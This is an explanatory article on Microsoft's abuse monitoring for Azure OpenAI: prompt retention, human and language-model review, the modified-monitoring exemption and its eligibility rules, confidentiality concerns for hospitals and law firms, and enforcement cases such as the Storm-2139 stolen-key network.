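# Microsoft's Abuse Monitoring Policy for Azure OpenAI and the Opt-Out from Human Review

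## How Microsoft began storing and reading flagged prompts, 2022 to mid-2024

Azure OpenAI is a service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's language and image models on Azure, its cloud computing platform. The customers are organisations that build their own software on the models, such as a help desk or a tool that summarises contracts. The customer's application sends a model text, called the prompt, and the model returns text, called the completion.

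Microsoft checks Azure OpenAI prompts and completions for misuse. Up to mid-2024, it kept a copy of all of them by default for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could read the ones its software had flagged. Approved customers could have both the storage and the human review switched off, which Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Most of what outsiders know about these rules comes from Microsoft's own documentation, which the company edits in place, so any description of a rule should include the date of the version it comes from.

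Azure OpenAI started in November 2021 and became generally available on 17 January 2023, according to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access* (2023). OpenAI also sells its models directly, and for confidentiality, the main difference is which company holds the data. Microsoft runs the models inside Azure. When Chung (2023) asked in *Azure OpenAI Service vs. OpenAI* whether prompts ever pass to OpenAI, a Microsoft moderator answered that they stay within Azure. Some Microsoft staff were also unsure of this. Rao (2023), an employee working with security data, asked in *how to disable sending telemetry and log data to open ai* how to stop the service from sending logs to OpenAI, and a colleague replied with the form for turning off Microsoft's own logging.

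OpenAI also keeps abuse monitoring logs by default for customers who buy from it directly. Under its API terms as of June 2026, it keeps these logs for up to 30 days, and they may contain prompts and responses.

### Misuse, filtering and monitoring

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, as it stood in July 2024, bans many kinds of content, including sexual exploitation of children, praise for terrorist groups, hate speech, encouragement of suicide, and working malware. It also bans uses that may involve no offensive text, such as building a social scoring system, inferring people's emotions from their faces, running a romantic chatbot, or letting a model decide about someone's job or finances without proper human oversight. Customers also may not go beyond the use case they declared when they applied for access.

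Microsoft enforces this with two systems. The first, the content filter, checks each request separately. While the model is answering, programs called classifiers score the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the filter blocks anything that exceeds the configured severity. The customer's application then gets either an error or an answer that is cut short, with the filter given as the reason. Microsoft's *GDPR and Generative AI* (2024), a guide for European public bodies, says this process needs no stored data and no human reader. By April 2026 Microsoft had renamed the filter Guardrails.

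Abuse monitoring looks at a customer's requests over time. A single prompt asking for a cheerful product review is unremarkable, while ten thousand of them may be a fake-review business, and a filter that judges each one separately has no way to notice. In February 2024 pwndps (2024), in *Introduction to Content filtering and Embeddings in Azure Open AI Service*, copied Microsoft's description of the monitoring into a forum post. The full text, on Microsoft's *content filter* forum page, has four steps:

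1. Classifiers score prompts and completions for harmful content.
2. Algorithms look for patterns in the customer's usage, such as how often harmful content turns up and how severe it is.
3. Authorised employees may read what the software has flagged, and confirm or correct its judgement.
4. If the abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. Most customers get a chance to explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can cost them their access.

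The sanction applies to the customer rather than the end user. In March 2024 Microsoft described a separate tool that reports suspicious end users to the customer, who can then deal with them.

Microsoft could spot patterns by saving only the classifiers' scores and discarding the text. But a reviewer checking the result needs the text, because a crime novelist and a stalker can both send violent prompts, and telling them apart requires reading a few. So the case for storing the text depends heavily on the case for human review.

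In this period, all of Azure OpenAI was under Limited Access, Microsoft's scheme for services and features that customers may use only after applying and meeting its criteria. Under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, as it stood in July 2024, applicants had to register and attest to every use they planned, and Microsoft decided at its sole discretion whether to grant access. Changing the content filter or abuse monitoring required a further application, which only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team could submit.

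### The December 2022 release note

Microsoft first documented the opt-out in December 2022, a month before the service became generally available, in *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft wrote that the service logged requests and responses to detect abuse and misuse, but that many customers needed more control over their data to meet privacy and security requirements. Those customers could now apply to "turn off the abuse logging for low-risk use cases". The entry's heading mentioned human review, but its text gave no storage period and did not identify the reviewers.

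The same batch of features let customers supply their own encryption keys. Microsoft said the keys protected training data and customised models, but did not mention the logged prompts.

According to the same entry, Microsoft had temporarily switched the content filters off by default and planned to bring them back in the first quarter of 2023. Customers who wanted the filters sooner had to contact support, and those who wanted them to stay off had to apply. The February 2023 entry lists the filters as on by default again. For some weeks, then, logging was the main automatic check on customers who hadn't changed their settings. A customer approved to turn off logging during that time could have had neither logging nor content filters.

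Microsoft announced general availability during this period, writing that content filters "constantly monitor" what goes into the service and what comes out. The classifiers may have kept running in the background without blocking anything. If they did not, the statement was wrong for a default subscription when Microsoft published it.

Microsoft said it offered the opt-out because it wanted "to strike a balance between regulatory / privacy needs and abuse prevention". A Microsoft employee quoted this line from the privacy page of the time in reply to a post on the company's question forum. In that post, *How to opt out the logging and human review process*, kaz (2023) wrote on 15 February that Japanese privacy law obliged them to opt out.

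Eight days later, the reply to Zhu (2023) in *How does Azure Open AI handles user input data?* gives more of the reasoning. Some customers in heavily regulated industries handle sensitive data and either do not want Microsoft to process it for abuse detection or have no right to allow it. If their use is also low-risk, exempting them while monitoring everyone else should reduce safety only slightly, and it lets Microsoft sell to a wider range of customers. This is sensible if Microsoft can tell in advance which customers are low-risk, since it would have no log of an exempt customer's use in which to discover a mistake.

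### The documents change in June 2023

The 30-day limit was in place by May 2023. Replying to Sarva's question about who could see stored data (*In terms of data confidentiality and security, which parties have access*, 2023), a Microsoft moderator said the service kept prompts and completions for up to 30 days. Authorised employees could review data that had triggered the automated systems. The moderator added that Microsoft used data not only to catch abuse but also "to develop and improve the quality of Azure's Responsible AI systems".

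Microsoft dropped that purpose from its main privacy page, *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, when it reorganised the page on 23 June 2023. It moved the description of abuse monitoring to a separate page and added a summary box and a change log. The new opening listed only providing the service and monitoring for violations as reasons for storing and processing data. In the summary box, Microsoft stated that it did not use prompts to improve any of its products. In the change log, it wrote that it had "updated and streamlined content" but did not mention the dropped purpose, so it is unclear whether the practice changed or only the description.

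The log also omits a change to where prompts could be processed. By June 2024, Microsoft had added a sentence to the page allowing prompts to move between Azure regions within the same geography for processing. This sentence was not in the version that Microsoft dated 23 June 2023, yet the log still had only its original entry.

The rules were public, but customers had to look for them. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* reported the 30-day storage, the human review and the exemption form at the end of June 2023. Legal Dive, relaying an investigation by Legaltech News, later described law firms surprised by terms that they could reach only through several linked documents. Michael Bommarito, who runs the legal technology company 273 Ventures, said that Microsoft had not hidden the terms but that "you had to be patient".

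### What Microsoft stored, and who could open it

According to Microsoft's privacy page in June 2024, the company stored "all prompts and generated content" for up to 30 days unless the customer had an exemption. Legal Dive described the retention as applying to prompts with hateful, sexual or violent content or content about self-harm, but by Microsoft's account harmless prompts were stored too, and flagging determined only what a person could read.

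Deleting the copies after a month limits how much a thief or dishonest insider could find. For a busy law firm, a month of prompts is still a lot of confidential material. Deletion also makes abuse harder to detect, because investigators cannot review copies older than a month.

Microsoft kept a separate store in each Azure region, a cluster of data centres in one area. A customer's prompts stayed in the region where the customer had set up the service, which helped organisations whose rules forbade keeping data abroad. Microsoft loosened this commitment in a September 2024 revision, which promised a separate store in each geography, a larger unit that can contain several regions.

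Within each store, Microsoft separated the data by resource, meaning a customer's own instance of the service, and every request included the resource's identifier. The separation is logical, so it relies on software rather than separate machines. It keeps one customer's prompts from mixing with another's, but it can't make them anonymous to Microsoft, because the monitoring is meant to trace patterns back to a customer.

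Reviewers could open prompts and completions only after the monitoring system had flagged them, which kept most customers' data from human review if the classifiers were reasonably accurate. But legal and medical work often involves violence and self-harm, and a classifier may flag a defence lawyer's legitimate prompt about a murder. For someone with a duty of confidentiality, having a stranger read a wrongly flagged prompt is itself the harm to avoid. Microsoft's page gave no figures for how often the system flagged prompts or how often reviewers found the flags mistaken.

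Reviewers also had to fetch each item by its request ID, which Microsoft calls a point-wise query. This prevented idle browsing through a customer's history, although Microsoft stated no limit on how many items a reviewer could fetch in one case. Reviewers worked on secure access workstations, which are computers locked down for sensitive tasks, making it harder for malware to copy the data.

Access was also "just in time". Reviewers had no standing permission, and a team manager had to approve each request for a limited period, which made an old or stolen account much less useful to an intruder. For support and troubleshooting, Microsoft offered Customer Lockbox, which let customers approve or reject access to their data, but its April 2024 description of abuse review mentions only approval by its own managers. In the four-step process, Microsoft emailed the customer after confirming abuse,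 and it did not promise to tell customers when a reviewer had read their prompts and cleared them.

In the April 2024 guide, Microsoft also wrote that authorised personnel might access the data to help with debugging as well as to prevent abuse. The privacy page describes only reviewers assessing potential abuse. Either the guide was loosely worded, or the privacy page left out a second reason for accessing the data.

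If a customer had deployed the service in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the Microsoft employees who could review its flagged prompts were located there too. This location rule addresses a restriction in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, on transferring personal data to other countries, since opening a file from abroad can count as a transfer. The privacy page's wording tied the rule to the deployment's location, so it did not cover the regions that Microsoft opened in Britain and Switzerland during 2023. The guide's wording is broader and covers customers who use the service "in Europe".

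Neither form of the promise covered customers elsewhere. In July 2024, Aoki Egle (2024) asked in *Abuse Monitoring human review location* whether reviewers for a company using the Japan East region would be in Japan or could be in Europe or the United States, and whether the company could at least be sure that they were not in China, North Korea or Russia. The question has no reply. The company knew that its prompts were stored in Japan, but not where someone might read them.

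Microsoft did not consider human review necessary for every product it built on these models. Copilot for Microsoft 365, its assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs, runs on a model hosted in Azure OpenAI. According to the April 2024 guide, abuse monitoring for Copilot happened in real time and gave Microsoft no standing access to customer data for human or automated review. Microsoft did not explain why it treated Copilot differently. A plausible reason is that it designed Copilot and controls what it does, whereas Azure OpenAI customers can build almost anything.

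In the same guide, Microsoft acknowledged that human review "may create a challenge for public sector customers", who must weigh the safety of the system against outsiders' access to their data, even under controlled conditions. Microsoft allowed these customers to apply for an exemption.

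## Who needed the exemption and what approval took, 2023 to 2025

The exemption mattered most to customers who held other people's confidential information, such as hospitals, law firms and researchers bound by data agreements. Many of them were not allowed to let a Microsoft employee read that material, however good the access controls were. To stop Microsoft from storing the material and having people review it, they had to apply for modified abuse monitoring, and approval required more than a good reason.

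### Applying

In February 2023, one form covered changes to both abuse monitoring and the content filter. A Microsoft employee told kaz, the customer who cited Japanese privacy law, to select the changes under question 24 and give the number of their approved application for access to Azure OpenAI. The employee did not answer kaz's questions about the eligibility criteria and what counted as a low-risk use. kaz, who believed the law required the opt-out, therefore had to apply without knowing whether they could qualify. By July 2024, Microsoft had separate forms for the filter and for monitoring.

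Applicants for the exemption, too, had to attest to a specific use. Microsoft granted the exemption "only for the use cases listed in this form", according to wording quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review Your Azure AI Prompts and Responses* in March 2024. Legal Dive reported that Microsoft also asked about the applicant's size and industry.

Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, whom Microsoft calls "managed", were eligible for the exemption. In its Limited Access FAQ as of July 2025, Microsoft told customers who did not know whether they were managed to apply and find out. It refused forms sent from personal email addresses and aimed to reply within 5 to 10 business days. Unmanaged customers could also submit the form, and Microsoft would contact them about any programme that might make them eligible, but it was not accepting requests to become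 managed.

Some applicants waited longer. In *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, 坂井 (2025) described applying on 14 May 2025 and receiving an email that promised a review within about 10 business days. By 3 June, 坂井 had received neither a decision nor a reply to a follow-up email. A Microsoft moderator gave no update, repeated the managed-customer rule and suggested asking the sales team to become a managed customer, although this was not possible according to the FAQ. *Legal Industry Players Missed a Microsoft AI Loophole*, by Marathe and Coyer, reported that law firms and legal vendors also found the exemption "far more complex and expensive" to get than Microsoft's online policy suggested.

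Approval applied to a subscription, the account through which an organisation pays for and manages a group of Azure resources. As of June 2024, Microsoft stored nothing from a subscription if it had approved the customer and the customer had then turned off abuse monitoring for that subscription. Other subscriptions stayed on the default, so a hospital could get approval for its research department and still have Microsoft store everything its billing office sent through a different subscription.

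### Checking that storage is off

An approved customer could check the result in two ways. In the Azure portal, the website for managing Azure resources, they could open the resource's overview page, click "JSON view" and look through the list of capabilities. Or they could run the command `az cognitiveservices account show` with the names of the resource and its resource group, which returns the same data. If storage was off, the list contained this entry:

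```
{
  "name": "ContentLogging",
  "value": "false"
}
```

If storage is on, Microsoft omits the ContentLogging entry rather than showing it with the value "true". An administrator could easily misread the missing entry as a sign that storage is off. The command covers one resource at a time, so a customer with several has to check each of them.

Microsoft gave the same instructions in its October 2025 text. The check can catch administrative mistakes, such as an approval that nobody applied or a resource in the wrong subscription. But the entry shows only Microsoft's own setting, and a customer cannot use it to confirm that no copy exists.

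### The stated ground for exemption

In June 2024 Microsoft offered the exemption only for uses that involved sensitive, highly confidential or legally regulated data and had a low likelihood of harmful outputs or misuse. A clinic summarising discharge letters would easily meet both conditions. A public chat service for people in crisis handles equally private data, but it would have been harder to classify as low-risk because anyone can type into it.

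Microsoft's privacy page still had this wording on 15 November 2024. By January 2025, Microsoft had removed it and referred readers to the abuse monitoring page. In the 2025 text of that page, Microsoft described the exemption as for customers who had highly sensitive or highly confidential data, or who otherwise "don't want or don't have the right" to permit storage and human review. Microsoft had dropped the condition about misuse and the mention of attesting to specific uses. Read literally, the new wording meant that customers could apply simply because they did not want human review.

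Microsoft's change log for the privacy page has an entry for 18 November 2024 about new AI review of prompts, but it doesn't mention the change to the ground for exemption. The two changes may be connected. If a language model could check exempt customers' prompts as they arrived, Microsoft had less need to pick harmless customers in advance. But Microsoft did not give this explanation, and it kept its additional eligibility criteria, so its staff may have continued to judge risk when they read the forms.

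### What stayed on after approval

Approval for the exemption did not turn off the content filter. That required a separate application, "Azure OpenAI Limited Access Review: Modified Content Filtering". *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025) reports one unsuccessful application. The filter poses little threat to confidentiality, but it can interfere with work. It could, for example, stop an exempt law firm from processing a witness statement in an assault case. As of June 2026, Microsoft let every customer adjust the filter's severity thresholds and required approval only to turn it partly or fully off.

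Some features also store data themselves. In January 2025 Microsoft listed these kinds:

- training files for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on the customer's own examples
- files of requests that a customer submits together for batch processing
- message histories, which the Assistants feature keeps in "threads"
- stored completions, a feature new in December 2024 that saves prompts with their answers so that customers can test or train models on them

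By October 2025 Microsoft had added the Responses API, which stores message history so that a conversation can continue over several turns. All this data is encrypted and stored in the customer's own resource, and the customer can delete it at any time. Customers therefore have much more control over it than over the abuse monitoring store. But the text is still on Microsoft's servers, so a hospital that has promised to leave no patient data with a cloud provider could break that promise even when ContentLogging is set to "false".

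Previews were another exception. In August 2024 Microsoft let customers test a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a web page called the "early access playground". It kept abuse monitoring on there, even for customers it had approved for modified monitoring, and warned that it might process prompts in any Azure OpenAI region. In January 2025 it added a general warning that previews might have different privacy practices. Under the supplemental terms for generative AI previews, authorised Microsoft employees may review flagged data unless a preview's documentation rules this out. An exempt customer who tested a preview model on a real case file could therefore expose the file to human review.

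### Hospital records

PhysioNet distributes medical data for research, including MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records. Researchers sign an agreement that forbids sharing the data with third parties. PhysioNet explained in a notice dated 18 April 2023, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, that this ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API. It suggested using Azure OpenAI instead, provided researchers opted out of human review.

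PhysioNet gave researchers two reasons to put on the form: the data was sensitive and misuse was unlikely, and the data agreement gave them no right to let Microsoft process the data for abuse detection. Both reasons closely follow Microsoft's wording, and the case was about as strong as an applicant could have. However, PhysioNet did not mention account teams, and a researcher with a convincing reason but no account team could still be ineligible.

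In August, Jeong (2024) asked Microsoft in *How can I opt out of human review for my data* whether completing the form was enough to comply. Jeong called it the "Additional Use Case Form", but Microsoft's July 2024 list had separate forms for adding use cases and for abuse monitoring. A moderator answered yes without correcting the name, and said applicants had to meet eligibility criteria but did not mention that they needed an account team. Completing the form only starts a review, so a researcher who relied on that answer could have sent hospital records to Azure while Microsoft was still storing them.

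PhysioNet had become much more cautious by 24 September 2025, the date of its guidance *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*. It now required that no outside AI service retain MIMIC data, and it strongly recommended running models locally. Researchers who used a cloud service anyway had to verify that its settings ensured zero retention, no training on the data and no human review. PhysioNet warned that even a service advertising zero retention might still retain data through internal logging or caching. It endorsed no platform and said it could not verify any company's practices.

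An approved Azure subscription might still meet these requirements if the researcher avoids the features that store data. But PhysioNet also told researchers not to use a service whose data handling they could not fully verify. Taken strictly, that instruction would exclude almost any cloud service, since customers can't inspect the provider's servers.

### Lawyers and client confidentiality

In March 2024 the lawyer Casey Flaherty wrote that he had been wrong to assume that trusting Microsoft with AI was the same as trusting it with stored files. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of his article, he objected that Microsoft employees could read flagged prompts and that customers without an account team could not prevent it. He added that Microsoft had opted its own Copilot assistant out of this review. Flaherty, who described himself as pro-Microsoft, urged customers to press the company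 to change its policy.

Flaherty was right about the rules, although the access controls make the risk smaller than it sounds. Reviewers could open only flagged items, so much routine contract work would probably never be reviewed. But these controls mainly guard against careless or dishonest staff, and Flaherty objected to review that Microsoft had authorised. Law firms already kept client files on Microsoft's servers, but according to Legal Dive, the company had no such retention policy for its other cloud services. With Azure OpenAI, it reserved the right to read client material to enforce its own rules.

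Whether a lawyer breaches a professional duty by accepting this depends on the jurisdiction. One key point in Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, a survey of the American states, is that lawyers must not enter confidential client information into a tool without adequate protection. That point does not define adequate protection.

The state's lawyer regulator was more specific in Illinois ARDC's *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025). Citing Microsoft's abuse monitoring page, Illinois ARDC advised that systems with these logs disabled are "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information. It did not forbid the default arrangement. To judge whether a lawyer's precautions are reasonable, Illinois ARDC pointed to five factors:

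1. how sensitive the information is
2. how likely disclosure is without further safeguards
3. what those safeguards would cost
4. how hard they are to put in place
5. how far they would hamper the lawyer's work for clients

A large firm with an account team can probably get the exemption with little more than paperwork, so doing sensitive work without it would be hard to defend. Because the chance of disclosure is low and a small firm may be unable to get the exemption, the default could be acceptable for its routine matters. But the regulator expects more safeguards as sensitivity rises, so a small firm should probably use another tool for its most sensitive files.

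Under Swiss criminal law, a breach of professional secrecy requires that an unauthorised person has actually learned the secret, and the mere possibility is not enough, according to *Das Potenzial von Open Source KI im Kontext von Datenschutz und Berufsgeheimnis* (Burkhalter, Rolshoven and colleagues, 2026), a study for a working group of the Bern bar association. The study also cites a legal commentary under which poorly secured files can already count as disclosure. For Azure, this suggests that storage alone would usually not be an offence, but a reviewer opening a flagged client file might complete one, unless the law treated the reviewer as the lawyer's assistant. The study recommends that small firms run an open model on their own server or on one rented from a trusted provider.

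Guidance from European data protection authorities on the exemption is hard to find. Some public bodies found ways to work without it. *Fragen & Antworten zur Nutzung des Microsoft Azure OpenAI Service* (Generative KI an Hochschulen in NRW, 2024) is a template for universities in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, with answers worked out with Microsoft. Under the template, a university accepts the 30-day storage but puts its own website and login between the user and Microsoft, so Microsoft does not learn who is asking. The university relies on its terms of use to keep personal data out of the prompts. This protects the user's identity well, but it does not protect a student whose medical note someone pastes into the chat.

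### The account-team requirement

Hussein (2025) wrote in *Managed customers* in March that Microsoft had rejected a startup's application to turn off the content filter. The reply was one word, "Unmanaged". The startup had thought it was managed because it belonged to Microsoft's startup programme and had a customer manager. It had applied because answers took about 50 seconds to begin, not because of confidentiality. But the same eligibility rule applied to abuse monitoring, and the reply suggests that account status alone could decide an application.

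The rule could put small law firms at a competitive disadvantage. A solo lawyer owes clients the same confidentiality as a large firm does, but is far less likely to have a Microsoft account team. An unnamed lawyer quoted by Legal Dive had expected AI to be "the leveler" that let them compete with big firms, and now felt "hindered".

Microsoft has a good reason to vet applicants, because it keeps no log of what exempt customers do. In 2025 it warned that detection may be less accurate without human review. Anyone can falsely claim on a web form to run a law firm, and automatic approval would give people planning abuse a reason to apply. An account team presumably knows who the customer is, what it does and whom to call when something looks wrong.

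Having an account team probably reflects a customer's spending more than its risk. A large company with dozens of public chatbots gives strangers more openings for misuse than two lawyers drafting wills. Microsoft could check a law licence or a hospital's research approval instead, though checking thousands of small applicants would cost money. Its case for the rule also weakened when it dropped the low likelihood of misuse from the stated ground, because that left account status as the clearest test in the public text. By June 2026 Microsoft had also opened the exemption to customers in an "eligible program".

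Small firms could also get the protection indirectly, by buying software from a company that had the exemption. Legal Dive reported that the legal software companies Relativity, NetDocuments, Clearbrief and Macro had it. But the Illinois ARDC pointed out that when a lawyer uses an application built on someone else's model, the application's provider controls how long the model provider keeps data. The firm has to rely on what the vendor tells it, because the ContentLogging entry is in the vendor's Azure account.

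## Language models take over most of the review, November 2024 to mid-2026

Until late 2024, Microsoft employees checked what the monitoring software had flagged. In November 2024 Microsoft announced in its release notes that language models would do this by default, and that people would read prompts only "when necessary and appropriate". It said language models would make detection more efficient and let it monitor for abuse without anyone reading prompts and completions.

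Unlike the older classifiers, a language model can use the surrounding text to assess a prompt, as an employee would, and Microsoft can run it on far more prompts than it could pay people to read.

The change also let Microsoft keep checking for misuse by customers who had modified abuse monitoring, because software could do the review without storing data or involving human reviewers.

### From a flag to a suspension

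The July 2025 and April 2026 versions of Microsoft's abuse monitoring page describe the whole process in nearly the same way. To see how it works, suppose that banks hire a small security firm to test their customer service chatbots. The firm runs copies of the chatbots on its own Azure resource, and its staff spend their days trying to jailbreak them, or trick them into ignoring their safety rules. The banks have agreed to the testing, but the traffic looks like an attack.

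As before, classifiers first score the firm's prompts and completions by type of harm and severity. They flag the tests that try to make a chatbot produce violent or hateful text.

Algorithms then score the firm's pattern of use. According to Microsoft, the score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, how the pattern is developing, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Microsoft's example of intentional behaviour is "recurring jailbreak attempts". The firm makes hundreds of these a week, so it would probably get a high score even though every attempt is authorised.

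Either a harmful-content flag or a suspicious pattern can send prompts to review. Microsoft may then take a sample of them and use a language model to check the earlier analysis and help decide what to do. Microsoft states that its monitoring system neither stores prompts that go through this automated review nor uses them for training. The best outcome for the firm is that the model classifies the prompts as a security test and the review ends. The model shouldn't clear the firm just because a prompt contains the words "authorised test", since an attacker could type them too.

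Microsoft may have an employee review a case if it is complex and the automated review's confidence is too low, or if the automated system is unavailable. The employee works under the access controls that applied before 2024 and uses set guidelines to confirm or correct the automated assessment. An employee might quickly see that a bank is running tests, but may have to read the bank's confidential instructions to its chatbot to find that out.

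If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, as it did before the change. The firm could send Microsoft its contracts with the banks and move its tests to a separate resource. Microsoft might accept this, but a bank's consent does not oblige it to.

A customer that does not deal with the problem may lose access temporarily or permanently. If the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer may lose access without the usual chance to explain. This is a problem for the firm because it deliberately makes repeated jailbreak attempts.

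### The October 2025 revision

On 3 October 2025 Microsoft extended its privacy page from OpenAI's models to all the models it hosts and sells itself, which it then called Azure Direct Models and now calls Models sold by Azure. A customer that switched from an OpenAI model to another developer's model in this group would therefore stay under the same monitoring.

Microsoft also came to rely more on catching misuse through monitoring and less on screening customers beforehand. By June 2026, it required a registration form only for certain restricted models and for changes to the content filter or abuse monitoring, so most customers could start without declaring what they planned to do.

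In the change log for October 2025, Microsoft wrote that it had "added clarifications on abuse monitoring and severe or recurring abuse". According to the updated page, Microsoft does not store exempt customers' prompts for abuse monitoring or have people review them, but software, including AI models, may still review prompts and completions as they pass through the service. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. Microsoft may also ask the customer to accept human review again, to reduce the risk that it will later slow or suspend the customer's service.

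"Clarifications" fairly describes part of this. In July 2025 Microsoft was already telling exempt customers to expect notices of potential abuse and to be ready to answer them, or risk an interruption. But the abuse monitoring page did not yet mention that Microsoft might ask a customer to give up the exemption.

Suppose the security firm has an account team and has won approval to opt out of human review. The classifiers and pattern scoring work as before, and a language model may read the firm's prompts as they arrive. But if the model can't clearly classify a prompt, no employee can review it. Microsoft then has to either ignore a possible attack or treat a possible test as abuse.

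If the firm chooses the second option, it can reply that it was running tests, but Microsoft has no stored text to check this against. The firm would have to provide its own records, assuming its contracts with the banks allow this. It could choose which records to show, which it couldn't do under the default arrangement. Or it could accept human review of its future prompts, which might break a promise to the banks.

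To detect recurring abuse, Microsoft must also keep some information about an exempt customer's earlier requests. This could be scores or counts rather than text, but Microsoft has not said what it keeps.

### The missing 30-day sentence

Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, noticed on 22 February that Microsoft's privacy page no longer included the sentence about storing all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. The sentence was still there in an archived copy from 23 September 2024. Simon asked on Microsoft's question forum whether the 30-day period still applied and requested a link to a document confirming it.

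A Microsoft employee replied two days later that the service still kept prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. The employee referred Simon to Microsoft's general data protection addendum for details but did not cite a specific passage. The privacy page still had no figure in May 2026, and its change log does not list the removal.

The retention period may well be the same as before. But a hospital that has to tell patients when their data will be deleted can rely much more on a sentence in official documentation than on a forum reply.

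The deleted sentence also contained the word "all". Without that word, the documents don't make clear how much customer data Microsoft stores under the default arrangement. Microsoft now refers to a data store "where prompts and completions are stored for human review", which could mean that it stores only what a person may need to read. But the same page says that reviewers can open data only once the system has flagged it or linked it to a suspicious pattern. That restriction would make most sense if the store also held unflagged data.

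The way the monitoring works also suggests broad storage of prompts. A pattern of abuse may become visible only after thousands of harmless-looking requests, and employees can read the early ones only if Microsoft kept them. Microsoft could instead start saving a customer's prompts once the pattern appears, but it has not said that it does.

Customers on the default arrangement should probably assume that Microsoft still stores everything for up to 30 days, as its employee's reply suggests. The promise that automated review stores nothing most likely means that the review makes no extra copy. When the model's review of a prompt is inconclusive, an employee may have to read the prompt, so a copy must exist somewhere.

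### Software as the reader

Many complaints about abuse monitoring were that people could read customers' text. The lawyer Casey Flaherty, for example, objected in 2024 that Microsoft employees could read client material. For exempt customers, automated review largely resolves this complaint, because no employee reads the text and Microsoft keeps no copy to read later. Automated review may also satisfy some secrecy laws. The Bern study found that a breach of secrecy under Swiss criminal law requires an unauthorised person to actually learn the secret, so a check by software alone would probably not be a breach.

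Customers on the default arrangement gain less. Microsoft employees presumably see fewer of their prompts, but the ones they do see may be the most sensitive. Microsoft brings in people when software is unsure about a complex case. A legal or medical prompt that involves violence or self-harm is much more likely to be such a case than a request to shorten a press release.

Some customers also object to having their data reviewed for abuse detection, whether a person or a model does it. PhysioNet's researchers, for example, had no right to let Microsoft process hospital records for that purpose. The exemption doesn't rule out automated review, so a customer whose contract forbids any processing for abuse detection would still have a problem after approval.

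For most other customers, one more automated check exposes very little, because they already send the text to Microsoft for a model to answer and the content filter already scans it. Abuse monitoring differs from the filter mainly in that it can end the customer's access to the service.

The check may also happen in another country. For ordinary deployments, Microsoft promises to process prompts within the customer's chosen geography, which presumably covers the reviewing model. For "Global" deployments, it may process them in any geography where it runs the model, although the abuse monitoring store stays in the customer's geography. Microsoft also promises that reviewers of European deployments are located in the European Economic Area, but this applies to employees and does not cover where the software runs.

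### Accuracy

Microsoft warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". The software may miss a careful abuser whose prompts look like ordinary business, which harms other people, such as the targets of a fraud. It may also wrongly flag a customer like the security firm, which then has to defend itself against a mistake that a human reviewer could have caught.

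The chapters on risk management and incident response in Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 reports on responsible AI don't show how large this problem is. They give no error rates for abuse monitoring and no count of the Azure customers that Microsoft warned, suspended or reinstated. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers improvements to Microsoft's classifiers and its response to incidents, and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has a longer account of monitoring after release.

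The closest figures to an error rate for the monitoring are in the 2026 report. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. But these submissions reported problems in Microsoft's AI products, so the figures don't measure how often the monitoring wrongly flags a customer or misses one who is abusing the service.

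In the 2026 report, Microsoft also acknowledges that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in tests where one AI system judges the output of another. This is a reason for caution about automated review because abuse monitoring relies on the same kind of judgement, though it may work better than the safety evaluations the researchers studied. Microsoft has published no figures that would let a customer compare a language model's decisions with an employee's.

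### Blocked accounts and stolen keys

A complaint from May 2026 describes one customer's experience of enforcement. Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, reported that Azure had warned of suspicious activity after one small batch of requests. Le, who was using free credits for startups, deleted the deployments involved, but Azure was still refusing to deploy any model several days later.

A moderator checked with the product team and replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource. The block was deliberate, and Le could not lift it by changing settings. Le would have to appeal, giving the subscription details, the resource name and a short explanation of the use. Two earlier replies, one written by AI, had recommended contacting Azure support instead. It is unclear from the thread whether Le appealed or regained access.

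The moderator listed possible causes of such a block, including repeated requests and very frequent ones, but did not say which applied to Le. Both kinds of request are normal when a company processes a large set of documents. The order of events also differs from the usual process, in which Microsoft emails the customer and gives it a chance to explain before cutting off access. Microsoft may have judged the activity severe, or it may have a faster procedure for temporary blocks that its abuse monitoring page leaves out. The complaint shows that a small customer can lose access for days without learning why, although a single case can't show how common this is.

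Sometimes abusive prompts come from someone other than the customer. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content. An API key is a string of characters that an application sends with each request to show that it may use the customer's account. Microsoft's investigation found that the keys were stolen and had come from public websites.

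Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In an amended complaint filed on 27 February 2025, Microsoft (2025) alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into the computers running Azure OpenAI, and named four people as the main developers of the software. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, which the company calls Storm-2139, that resold the access and gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and The Record reported that these let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group.

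Abuse monitoring traces requests to the customer's resource, so prompts sent with a stolen key look like the customer's own. An email from Microsoft may be the first sign a company gets that its key has been stolen. Suspending the account immediately stops the thief but also shuts down the company's own applications. When someone is producing sexual images of real people, Microsoft has a good reason to act before hearing the customer's explanation, even though the customer may be innocent.

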